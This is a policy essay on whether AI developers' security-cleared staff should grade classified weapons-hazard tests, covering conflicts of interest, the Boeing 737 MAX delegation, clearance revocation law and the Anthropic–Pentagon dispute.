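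An intelligence officer might reasonably decide that a scientist marking a model's answers needs reference data on weapons, but not last week's report on a group trying to build one. Yet the report might show that the group already understands the physics and is struggling with something else, in which case she is testing the wrong subject. OpenAI's cleared researchers could have the same problem, since access for a military deployment doesn't entitle them to intelligence about weapons programs.

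Government testers must also show a need to know, but they can do so more easily because their work is plainly a government task and they can ask a government colleague to make the case for them. Company staff also face limits on combining what they learn. Under the NISPOM, a contractor may not give one agency's classified information to another without specific authorization from the agency that controls it. A company team working with both the NNSA and the NSA would therefore need authorization from each before sharing its classified information with the other.

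A specialist's knowledge also goes out of date after she leaves government, faster for some hazards than for others. The physics of an old warhead hardly changes, but a cyber specialist's knowledge of which software flaws an adversary is using could be stale within months. A specialist's memory of what is classified can also become outdated, because the Energy Department reviews its nuclear classification guides at least every five years and declassifies information that no longer meets its criteria. If she relies on memory, she may withhold something she is now free to share.

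Supporters of in-house clearance could reply that regular contact with the government would solve much of this:

- In joint sessions, government experts and cleared company staff would test the model together. The experts could steer the questions using intelligence that they don't have to reveal.
- In a secondment, a company engineer would work at a weapons laboratory for a few months, or a government scientist would work at the company. The scientist would bring current knowledge, at least at first.
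- Repeated briefings would take less of everyone's time, but staff could ask only about what the agency chose to present. If a briefing isn't part of a specific contract, the company must return or destroy any classified material from it within a year.

These ideas seem good, and joint sessions look best to me because they use both kinds of context while the model is still answering questions. There seems to be no published evidence on how well any of them works for AI hazard tests, and all of them would take up the time of government experts, who may be scarce. Joint sessions could also take place in a government building with a few cleared company liaisons, so they are a weak argument for building a secure site at the company.

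### What outsiders found that companies had missed

The argument for fuller context also depends on company staff knowing their own safeguards best. They know how the safeguards are supposed to work, but outsiders have repeatedly found weaknesses in them. The American and British government testers mentioned earlier found weaknesses at Anthropic, and the British testers also found some at OpenAI.

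These testers knew less about how the models worked than the people who built them, and presumably succeeded because they tried things the builders hadn't thought of. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that outside reviewers' different expertise and methods can expose a company's blind spots. A cleared employee who has spent two years with the safeguards team may come to share its assumptions, and knowing more about the training process wouldn't necessarily help.

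The published cases don't show whether outsiders or insiders are better testers. Companies have little reason to list every weakness their own staff found and fixed, so outsiders' discoveries probably get disproportionate attention. The cases also concern ways around safeguards, and no published account shows that the finding depended on classified information. They are a good reason to keep outside testers but provide little evidence about which group would better recognize classified information.

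Government testers also see models from several developers, an advantage that a clearance can't give company staff. If one company's model gives a worrying answer, they can put the same question to another company's model that week. A cleared employee would normally see only her own company's models. Under the NISPOM, one contractor may share classified information with another only for a contract or other government purpose, or with the agency's authorization, so she couldn't simply call her counterpart at a rival to compare classified findings.

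## Conflicts of interest when a developer's staff judge its own model

A cleared scientist who grades a model's answers at an AI company is paid by the company that wants to release the model. This gives her a conflict of interest, a personal stake that could bias a judgment other people rely on, even if she never lies or notices the bias. Hazard assessments leave a lot of room for such bias because no instrument can measure "real help towards a weapon". Two honest experts can disagree about whether the same half-correct answer is alarming, so a stake in the release could change an assessment by influencing only the close calls.

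### The same odds, two different decisions

An invented example shows how far a company and the public can drift apart while agreeing on every fact. Suppose that delaying a release costs 1, in any unit, and that the harm the model might do would cost 100. Suppose also that holding the model back is certain to prevent the harm. If the probability of harm is p, releasing the model has an expected cost of 100 × p, so society should hold it back when:

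100 × p > 1, which means p > 1%

Now suppose the company bears the whole cost of the delay but only a tenth of the harm, because most of the victims would be strangers. The harm costs the company 10, so it holds the model back only when:

10 × p > 1, which means p > 10%

When the probability of harm is between 1 and 10 percent, the company gains from a release that leaves society worse off. At 5 percent, the expected harm to society is 5, while a delay would cost only 1. The company's expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the 1 it saves by releasing on time.

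The one-tenth share is made up, and the real figure could be much higher. Lawsuits and lost customers make a company pay for harm to others, and the government can too. In June, for example, export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. A company that bore half the harm would hold the model back above 2 percent, which is close to society's threshold. Some of the losses from a delay fall on customers instead of the company, which also lowers the company's threshold.

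Competition weakens the assumption that holding the model back prevents the harm. If a rival is about to release something similar, a delay might prevent only a fifth of the harm. Society's threshold then rises to 5 percent and the company's to 50 percent. Developers are right that competition makes holding a model back less worthwhile, but the company's threshold is still ten times society's.

### How the pull reaches the tester

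A company's incentives matter here only if they affect the person who grades the answers, most obviously through equity. Suppose a tester owns $1 million of her employer's shares, a delay would cut their value by 1 percent, and a disaster traced to the model would halve it. A delay would cost her $10,000, and a disaster would cost her $500,000 if it came while she still held the shares. If a harmful release has a one in five chance of causing a disaster in that time, her expected loss from it is $100,000. Considering only her money, she would hold the model back if she put the chance that its release would be harmful above 10 percent, the same threshold as the company's.

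Other pay packages give very different results:

| Tester's pay (invented) | Cost to her of a delay | Expected cost to her if the model does harm | Threshold on money alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares she can sell soon | $10,000 | $100,000 | 10% |
| The same shares and a $20,000 bonus for an on-time release | $30,000 | $100,000 | 30% |
| The bonus and no shares | $20,000 | $0 | No probability is high enough |
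| Shares she can't sell for years, with a four-in-five chance that a disaster comes first | $10,000 | $400,000 | 2.5% |

The release bonus does more damage than the shares because it rewards speed and is paid before anything goes wrong. An employee who owns shares bears some of the loss if the model causes harm, and more of it if she has to keep them for years.

A tester's career can have the same effect as a bonus. If she holds up a release, her colleagues learn about it within days, and they will remember it if she turns out to be wrong. A hazard she missed might not surface for years, and investigators might never trace it to that model. A deadline can also raise the company's threshold without anyone discussing probabilities. This happens if she has read only 120 of 200 flagged answers by the release date and somebody decides to count the unfinished test as a pass.

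None of this predicts what a real tester would do. Most people would give up far more than $30,000 to prevent a mass killing, and a former weapons scientist probably understands the stakes better than most. But she would object to a release only if she believed the model was dangerous, and wanting the release to go ahead can affect that belief. In ordinary testing, a colleague with no stake in the schedule might notice that her grades had become lenient, but when the reference material is classified, few colleagues may be able to see what she compared the model's answers with.

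### What cleared employees owe the government

The obligations that come with a security clearance are serious, but they don't cover how employees judge their employer's model. Supporters of in-house clearance could reply that cleared employees, unlike ordinary ones, have passed a government investigation and signed a secrecy agreement that their employer can't waive. Someone who breaks that agreement can lose a career and may go to prison.

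A cleared employee's main duty is to protect secrets under the storage, marking and need-to-know rules already described. The employee must also report security concerns, such as suspicious approaches from foreigners, the loss of classified material, or signs that a colleague has become a risk.

The government's ordinary security rules don't require a hazard judgment to be accurate. Suppose a cleared weapons physicist on the developer's staff decides that the model's answer about warheads is too vague to help anyone, and nearly every other weapons physicist would disagree. If she locked the transcript in the right safe and reported her last trip abroad, she has still met every obligation of her clearance.

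Two duties come close. The first is the rule, described earlier, that people with access to Restricted Data must send material that may contain it to a trained classifier. This means a second person reads some of the worrying answers. But the classifier decides whether the text contains a secret, and clear instructions assembled from unclassified chemistry papers could be dangerous without containing one.

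The second is the federal law against knowingly making a materially false statement to the government. It would apply to a tester who told an agency that a model had failed to answer when she had watched it succeed, but not to one who sincerely rated a good answer as mediocre.

The background check for a security clearance doesn't help much with conflicts of interest either. Investigators worry about debts because a person who needs money is easier to bribe. They have no similar reason to worry about an employee with a fortune in her employer's shares, although for a hazard test the shares may matter more than any debts.

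An agency's agreement with the developer could require testers to send the agency their own estimates and reasons, whatever the company decided to do. Because the duty would come from the agreement, the agency could also impose it on a company's uncleared testers for unclassified work.

### Boeing employees acting for the aviation regulator

Aviation has much more experience with company employees making safety judgments on the public's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify new aircraft designs in the United States, delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' staff. At Boeing, these employees, called authorized representatives, examine designs and tests for the FAA, but Boeing pays and supervises them.

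The best-known failure of this system involved the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Boeing's share of the checking grew as the design progressed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. An international review panel counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the panel and the Transportation Department's inspector general made several of the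 same main criticisms.

Communication with the FAA had also become less direct. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers as representatives, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives itself, and company managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The change had a reasonable purpose, since FAA experts had been getting too many inquiries. But an engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that people in his position once knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

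In November 2016, near the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed the employees who served as the FAA's representatives about undue pressure. More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80 percent of those had met it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, representatives mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of being both a company expert and the FAA's representative. When Congress asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the survey, he stressed instead that 97 percent understood the process for reporting pressure.

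About a third of the representatives answered the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer, so the 39 percent figure may overstate how common it was. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also described this group both as perceiving "potential" undue pressure and as believing they had experienced it. Neither description shows how often pressure changed a decision. Even if nobody who skipped the survey had felt any pressure, at least one representative in eight would still have perceived some.

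In most of the committee's examples from the MAX, nobody told the FAA about a concern. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew about this result between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2016, a representative asked whether repeated MCAS activation would be hard for pilots to counteract. Boeing reviewed the question, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor changes, and the FAA never heard about the concern.

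In 2013, a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system because, according to an internal email, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's lawyers disputed the committee's reading and pointed out that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use only.

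These cases resemble the risk at AI companies more closely than the survey does. A cleared tester who finds that a model gives a dangerous answer once in 300 attempts may mention it to a colleague, hear that the new filter will probably catch it, and move on. Nobody has threatened her, and she may even be persuaded. The government doesn't learn about the answer unless she is required to report even the results that the company thinks it has explained.

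The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its representatives were "adequately independent". The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports the office's further findings that the program didn't stop representatives from having conflicting duties and that interference with them "remains a concern".

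### The 2020 reforms

In December 2020, Congress made it illegal for a supervisor at a company that makes large airliners to interfere with a representative's work for the FAA. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the supervisor can personally face a civil penalty. Interference includes threats and harassment, but it also includes giving representatives other duties that conflict with their FAA work, so a badly designed job can count as interference even if nobody behaves badly.

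Representatives must promptly report interference to a designated office at the company. That office investigates and sends the report and its findings to the FAA. The U.S. Code also requires the FAA itself to approve each representative selected since January 2022, though Boeing can still choose the candidates. Congress ordered extensive changes to the FAA's own oversight as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

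The FAA has also used fines. HSToday reported that Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had set up its delegated unit improperly and put undue pressure on its members. In the other, it alleged that Boeing had pressured them over an airworthiness inspection. The sum is very small for a company of Boeing's size. The FAA said the new law would allow larger penalties.

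It is hard to tell how well the reforms have worked. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) wrote that Boeing personnel still felt pressure to put production speed ahead of quality. This suggests that a ban on interference leaves the commercial pressure in place, but the finding was about Boeing's personnel in general, so it doesn't show that representatives were still making biased decisions.

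### Where the comparison fails

A security clearance does not give an AI developer's staff the kind of legal authority that the FAA delegated to Boeing's representatives. When one of those representatives found that a part met the standard, the finding counted towards a certificate that Boeing needed before airlines could fly the plane. An AI developer needs no such certificate, so its cleared tester's verdict has no legal force.

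A biased verdict from a cleared tester is less dangerous in one respect, because nobody has promised the public that it replaces the government's. But the tester has none of the protections that Congress gave Boeing's representatives. Her clearance doesn't make it illegal for a manager to pressure her about a hazard grade, and no agency has to approve her to do the grading.

The comparison with the FAA's reliance on Boeing's judgment becomes much closer if the government stops testing a model because the company has cleared staff. Officials would then be relying on the company's judgment, and would have delegated the testing in practice without a law specifying who may do it or what they must report.

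Aviation also had more to check the judgments against. Aircraft are judged against written standards, and a crash leaves wreckage and flight data. Hazard grades have no comparable standard, and if a model helps someone plan an attack, investigators may never find the conversation. A lenient tester could therefore go uncorrected for much longer.

The comparison can also make delegation look worse than it is. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were approving most of the certification work on their own aircraft. In 2018, four of them approved about 94 percent of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that the program didn't cause every problem with the MAX, and said the long run of safe years had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. Company employees can evidently make many sound judgments about their employer's product.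 They had the most trouble with a new system that their employer had a strong commercial reason to call a minor change, and AI developers produce new systems every few months.

### Conflicts on the government side

Sending the test to the government replaces the developer's conflicts of interest with those of officials, which can run in the opposite direction. Suppose, in the invented example, that the public would blame an official for the whole harm, but the official would feel only a tenth of the loss from a delay. The official would hold the model back when 100 × p > 0.1, or when the probability of harm is above 0.1 percent. At half a percent, the official would block the model even though society would be better off with its release.

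Officials can also feel pressure from industry. In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents from the aircraft certification service thought external pressures, such as those from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed replied, so this is weak evidence about the agency as a whole. It is still a reason not to assume that working for the government makes someone independent of the companies.

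The federal AI testing center, then called CAISI, had its own dispute over independence in April 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to become its director. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that he was pushed out after four days, and cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relayed the Post's account that he was asked to resign and that the White House had only then realized where he used to work.

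Both of these versions come from the same newspaper, and the Commerce Department gave a milder one. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

If the Post is right, officials may have had a legitimate concern. A director who has given up the financial interest can still have friends at Anthropic, share its assumptions or go back to work there later, and so might trust the company's explanations a little too readily. But the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. If officials removed Burns because they wanted someone less friendly to Anthropic, they introduced a bias of their own. The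 public accounts don't show which reason they had.

The case also shows how hard it is to find people with the right knowledge and no ties. Many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models work at a few companies. A recusal rule, under which officials stay out of decisions about former employers, would have barred Burns from decisions about OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the five developers with testing agreements. An ordinary tester could still work on the other three, but a director would find it harder to recuse himself because his decisions about budgets and methods affect all five.

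Critics can treat even indirect ties as conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a technology adviser to President Biden and staff he brought in had links to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, which some people called a conflict of interest. A rule that excluded everyone with such indirect ties would leave few people to do the testing. This is less of a problem for nuclear weapons experts, who mostly come from government laboratories or the armed forces.

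Those laboratories may have a different conflict, because they use the models too. Los Alamos, which runs an OpenAI model on a classified network, would be an obvious source of experts to judge OpenAI's next one. The conflict is even clearer at the NSA. In April, Mitchell relayed an Axios report that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available to only about 40 organizations because of its hacking abilities. In June, the agency joined technical talks about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The NSA's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June executive order.

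An agency that tests a model it also uses could be biased in either direction. If it relies on the model, it might play down a problem that could take the model offline. If it wants an advantage over other users, it might exaggerate the danger so that the developer restricts everyone else. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, and its experience as a user probably makes its testers better informed, but as a customer it still has a stake in the results.

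### Remedies inside the company

A developer can reduce the conflict in several ways without giving up in-house clearance.

The simplest change is to move the cleared testers out of the team that ships the model, so that the manager responsible for the launch date doesn't also write their performance reviews. Boeing's experience suggests that a separate unit isn't enough if managers can filter what it tells the regulator. The testers must be able to contact the agency's experts directly, without asking permission each time.

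Secrecy makes it harder for testers to report to someone without a stake in the release, because few people at the company are allowed to hear the details of a finding. The obvious person to tell is the cleared senior official, often the chief executive, who has a great deal to lose from a delay. A cleared outside director would be a better choice, if the agency agrees that the director needs to know. Separating testers from the engineering team also has a drawback, since the case for in-house testing depends partly on the two working closely together. It seems possible to keep their daily contact and move only decisions about the testers' pay and promotion outside the team.

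A company should not pay testers a bonus for releasing on time. In the invented example, dropping the bonus cuts the tester's threshold from 30 percent to 10 percent. The right policy on shares is less obvious. Replacing them with a higher salary removes her stake in the release but also her stake in avoiding a disaster. Making her keep them for years lowers the threshold to 2.5 percent, though it would also give her a reason to protect the share price by keeping quiet about an embarrassing result. A plain salary is probably better for someone whose main job is to report bad news, and it is easier to explain to outsiders. She would still have an interest in promotion and in staying on good terms with her colleagues.

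A company can promise not to punish testers who object to a release. The Boeing survey gives reason to doubt such promises, since nearly everyone understood how to report pressure but 29 percent still feared the consequences. It would be better to make disagreement routine. Each tester could record a grade and reasons before hearing anyone else's, and the company could send the agency the full record, including the grades it overruled. Testers would then not have to decide whether a concern was serious enough to justify bypassing a manager.

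The aviation reforms are a partial model. They forbid interference and require people to report it, but the report goes first to an office of the company under suspicion. An agreement for classified hazard tests could require that the report go to the agency at the same time. Whistleblower law would provide some backup if the promise failed.

The company should also set its threshold before the results come in. If management and the agency have agreed what a model must do to count as dangerous, and that an unfinished test doesn't count as a pass, the tester has fewer borderline results to judge. It is also easier to see when somebody changes the threshold.

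**Outside re-tests.** Government experts, or cleared outside evaluators working on site at the company, could regrade a sample of the answers. Unlike the other remedies, this can reveal bias without anyone having to work out the testers' motives. The outside graders should draw the sample themselves, mostly from answers the company graded as harmless, and should not see the company's grades until they have finished.

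Suppose 5 percent of the answers graded harmless are actually dangerous. A random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.5 percent are dangerous, the chance falls to about 26 percent, and the experts would need roughly 600 answers to get back to 95 percent. Re-testing a small sample can therefore catch a tester who is often too lenient, but it will probably miss rare mistakes.

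If the company's testers and the outside experts disagree about ten answers, and the company gave the milder grade every time, chance is an unlikely explanation. If each side were equally likely to give the milder grade, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. But the experts could be too strict, so a third person would have to review the ten answers before anyone blamed the company.

A tester who would prefer not to find a problem may avoid questions that are likely to reveal one. A re-test can't catch this, because the answers she did collect will all pass. The outside experts therefore also need some time with the model itself.

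## Dependence on the government that grants the clearance

If a developer's own staff need clearances to finish a safety test, whoever grants the clearances can stop the test. Officials could use that power for reasons that have nothing to do with security, and a developer might give way before they had to. The argument goes like this:

1. The company comes to rely on cleared staff for part of its safety testing.
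2. The government can take the clearances away for almost any reason, and courts will rarely intervene.
3. Without them, the company has to delay a model or release it partly tested.
4. To avoid this, the company gives the government what it wants on other matters, such as looser limits on military use or silence about a policy.

The claim about the courts is close to right. The claims about what the company would lose, and what it would give up to avoid that loss, depend much more on how it has arranged its testing and business.

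### What a court will review

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had denied a civilian employee a clearance and removed him from a job that required one. A federal board could review the removal, but the Supreme Court held that the board could not decide whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance, because Congress had not clearly given the board that power. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* explains that the Court saw a clearance decision as a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and left such predictions to the agency responsible.

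Lower courts have applied this rule broadly. In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a case brought by Kelli-Ann Reilly, a financial analyst who had worked at the FBI for 26 years. She said the FBI had revoked her clearance to punish her political views, after she told a supervisor that the 2020 election involved irregularities. The judge called her allegations "profoundly troubling" but held that he had no jurisdiction, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026). In that part of the country, the rule also covers suspensions and investigations, so if a company's testers lost access "pending review," a court there might never examine whether the review was genuine.

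Courts will still hear a claim if they can resolve it without second-guessing the security judgment, which may be possible when an employee objects to how the employer reacted. A few judges have gone further and ruled on the government's motive.

The best-known of these cases is that of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In March 2025 Trump revoked his clearance and those of several other prominent people. In December Judge Amir Ali sided with Zaid, finding in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the government had revoked his clearance because he represented clients it disliked, work that the First Amendment protects. The government restored the clearance while it appealed, but Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al* reports that the government left open the possibility of revoking it again for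 new reasons.

An appeals court heard the case in May 2026 and had apparently not ruled by late November. Much of the hearing was about whether courts can review such decisions. Zaid's lawyer argued that his client had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, and that the president had made the decision before any agency looked at the case, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. If Zaid wins on that ground, the ruling may not help many other people, because an agency that followed the usual steps and recorded a security reason would be much harder to challenge, even if its real motive was the same.

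The government claims almost unlimited power to revoke clearances. On the day of the Zaid hearing, its lawyer told the same court that a president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision (Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The lawyer was answering a hypothetical question, not stating a policy, but a company would have little protection against revocation if the government won.

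That argument came up in an appeal over executive orders against four law firms. The orders had also targeted the clearances of people who worked there. The firms sued and largely won in 2025. Another firm, Paul Weiss, settled by promising $40 million of free legal work for causes it shared with the administration, and Trump withdrew his order. The settlement is evidence that a firm may give way on unrelated matters, though the order had also threatened Paul Weiss's access to federal buildings and its clients' government contracts, which probably worried it more than the clearances did.

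A company that wins in court may still get its ruling too late. Zaid waited nine months for his. In that time, a developer that releases a new model every few weeks would have had to decide on many models without its cleared team.

The government could also affect the whole team by acting against a single company official. A company can keep its clearance only if certain officials, usually including the chief executive, hold clearances themselves. National Law Review warns that revoking an officer's clearance could put the company's eligibility at risk.

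### Krebs and SentinelOne

The closest precedent for the argument involves SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. Chris Krebs, then an executive there, had run the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency during the 2020 election and publicly rejected Trump's claims that the election had been stolen. In April 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered an investigation of his time in government. Trump also told agencies to suspend, pending a review, the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, and he named SentinelOne as one of them.

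SentinelOne promised to cooperate. It said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum to fight it independently, and said the decision was his alone. It is less clear how the review of his colleagues' clearances ended.

The SentinelOne case shows that one employee's past statements can put the clearances of a company's whole cleared staff at risk. Clearances were a small part of SentinelOne's business. An AI developer's entire classified testing team could be fewer than ten people, so a similar order could end that testing in a day while barely affecting revenue.

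The episode is weaker evidence that the company gave in to pressure. If Krebs's account is right, SentinelOne didn't push him out. But it lost a prominent critic of the president within days, and an AI company with a cleared team might hesitate to hire someone like him.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of whether a developer with a clearance will yield, because the government made a specific request and Anthropic refused it. The account below comes mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

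In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

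On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of its contracts. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. In the court's description of the meeting, he did not threaten Anthropic's clearances.

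Anthropic refused again. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company and issued the formal designation in early March. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

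Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. It also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation, with an official writing "we are very close here", which would be unusual if the Pentagon suspected the company of sabotage.

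On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favor because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. They also found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which they attributed to the failed contract talks.

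The designation therefore still stands under one law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to the request, since it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) was more cautious, calling such requests generally unlikely to succeed but giving this one better odds than usual because of the dissent and the conflicting California ruling.

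The appeals court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a federal agency as an example of unreliability, which should worry anyone who designs safeguards. The judges appear to have meant a 2025 episode in which Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

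A hazard test often leads a company to make its model refuse more questions, and a disease agency will run into those refusals more often than most users. If the government can later treat those refusals as evidence against the company, engineers have a reason to make safeguards weaker than the test results suggest. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials raised a similar concern in October, warning that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards and would let the government punish any company that falls out of favor.

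### Whether the dispute reached clearances or testing

Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance to lose. The California court found that the Pentagon's security agency, DCSA, had granted it after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage restrictions were in place at the time, so DCSA evidently didn't see them as a security problem then.

There is no public sign that the government withdrew this clearance. In August 2026, five months after the designation, Anthropic was still advertising for someone to join the team that manages its facility clearances and classified contracts. This is not proof, because the job notice could be out of date and a suspension of a few individuals might never become public. But if the government had revoked the whole company's clearance during the two lawsuits, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to mention it.

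Anthropic's clearance could still have become easier to lose. A company needs a legitimate government requirement to get a facility clearance, and the Pentagon canceled its own contracts with Anthropic. If no other agency needed Anthropic to have classified access, DCSA could presumably end the clearance for that reason, without accusing the company of anything.

Civilian testing continued. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Anthropic had renegotiated its agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, and that the agreement and the designation were both in effect. The center was still testing an Anthropic model in June. Whether the agreement has changed since then isn't public.

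It is unclear whether the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, treated Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology as an order to stop classified testing of it. The surviving designation covers Pentagon procurement, and the NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the designation alone shouldn't prevent the NNSA's tests. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model in June.

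The dispute therefore gives the argument only partial support. The government punished a developer severely over contract terms, and a court found the punishment retaliatory. But the government used its power as a buyer, and the publicly known tests continued. Anthropic also didn't yield, even though it risked losing a clearance, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and much more business. A less wealthy company, or one with less of its reputation tied to safety, might have yielded.

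### An order that reached uncleared staff

The June export-control letter to Anthropic shows that the government can interrupt a company's work on its own models without changing anyone's security clearance. The Commerce Department's license requirement covered any foreign person, so Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until June 30.

The letter could apply to people inside Anthropic's offices because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. A company that wants to keep a foreign employee on controlled work must apply for a license for that one person and keep them off the work while it waits.

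Just Security notes that the June settlement covered only those two models, so the department could do the same to any developer's next model. It also suggests that companies may have to keep some foreign employees out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model. Uncleared staff do this work when they screen a model before passing questions to the government. External escalation therefore needs the government's permission from the first step, at least for a company with many foreign researchers.

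A cleared in-house team would have made Anthropic slightly less vulnerable to this order, because the license requirement applied to foreign persons and cleared testers are almost always US citizens. The team could have kept testing the two models in June while some of its uncleared colleagues were locked out.

### Termination, waivers and help with vetting

Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5. It requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security systems to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors.

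One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could conflict with hazard testing. Suppose a test shows that a model reveals too much about nerve agents, and the developer retrains it. If the Pentagon uses the same model, the developer may need approval before it updates the Pentagon's copy. The solution is to keep a separate government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and to fix the public one immediately.

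The White House text lets agency heads grant waivers of up to a year where a relationship is necessary for national security. The examples include "test and evaluation arrangements" and sharing intelligence about threats. An agency head must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The wording on tests probably refers to tests of systems that the government might use, but it seems broad enough to cover hazard tests too.

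A one-year waiver is more useful for keeping an existing team at work during a dispute than for building a new one. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, so a company that started from nothing would still be waiting when its waiver ended. A company that already had a facility clearance but needed new Top Secret staff would wait 243 days at DCSA's recent average, which would leave about four months to test.

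Contract termination is easier to challenge than the loss of a clearance. Morgan Lewis (2026) described a recent case in which the Court of Federal Claims let foreign-aid contractors sue over mass terminations they said were in bad faith. A developer could make a similar claim, although money paid years later wouldn't restore a testing program.

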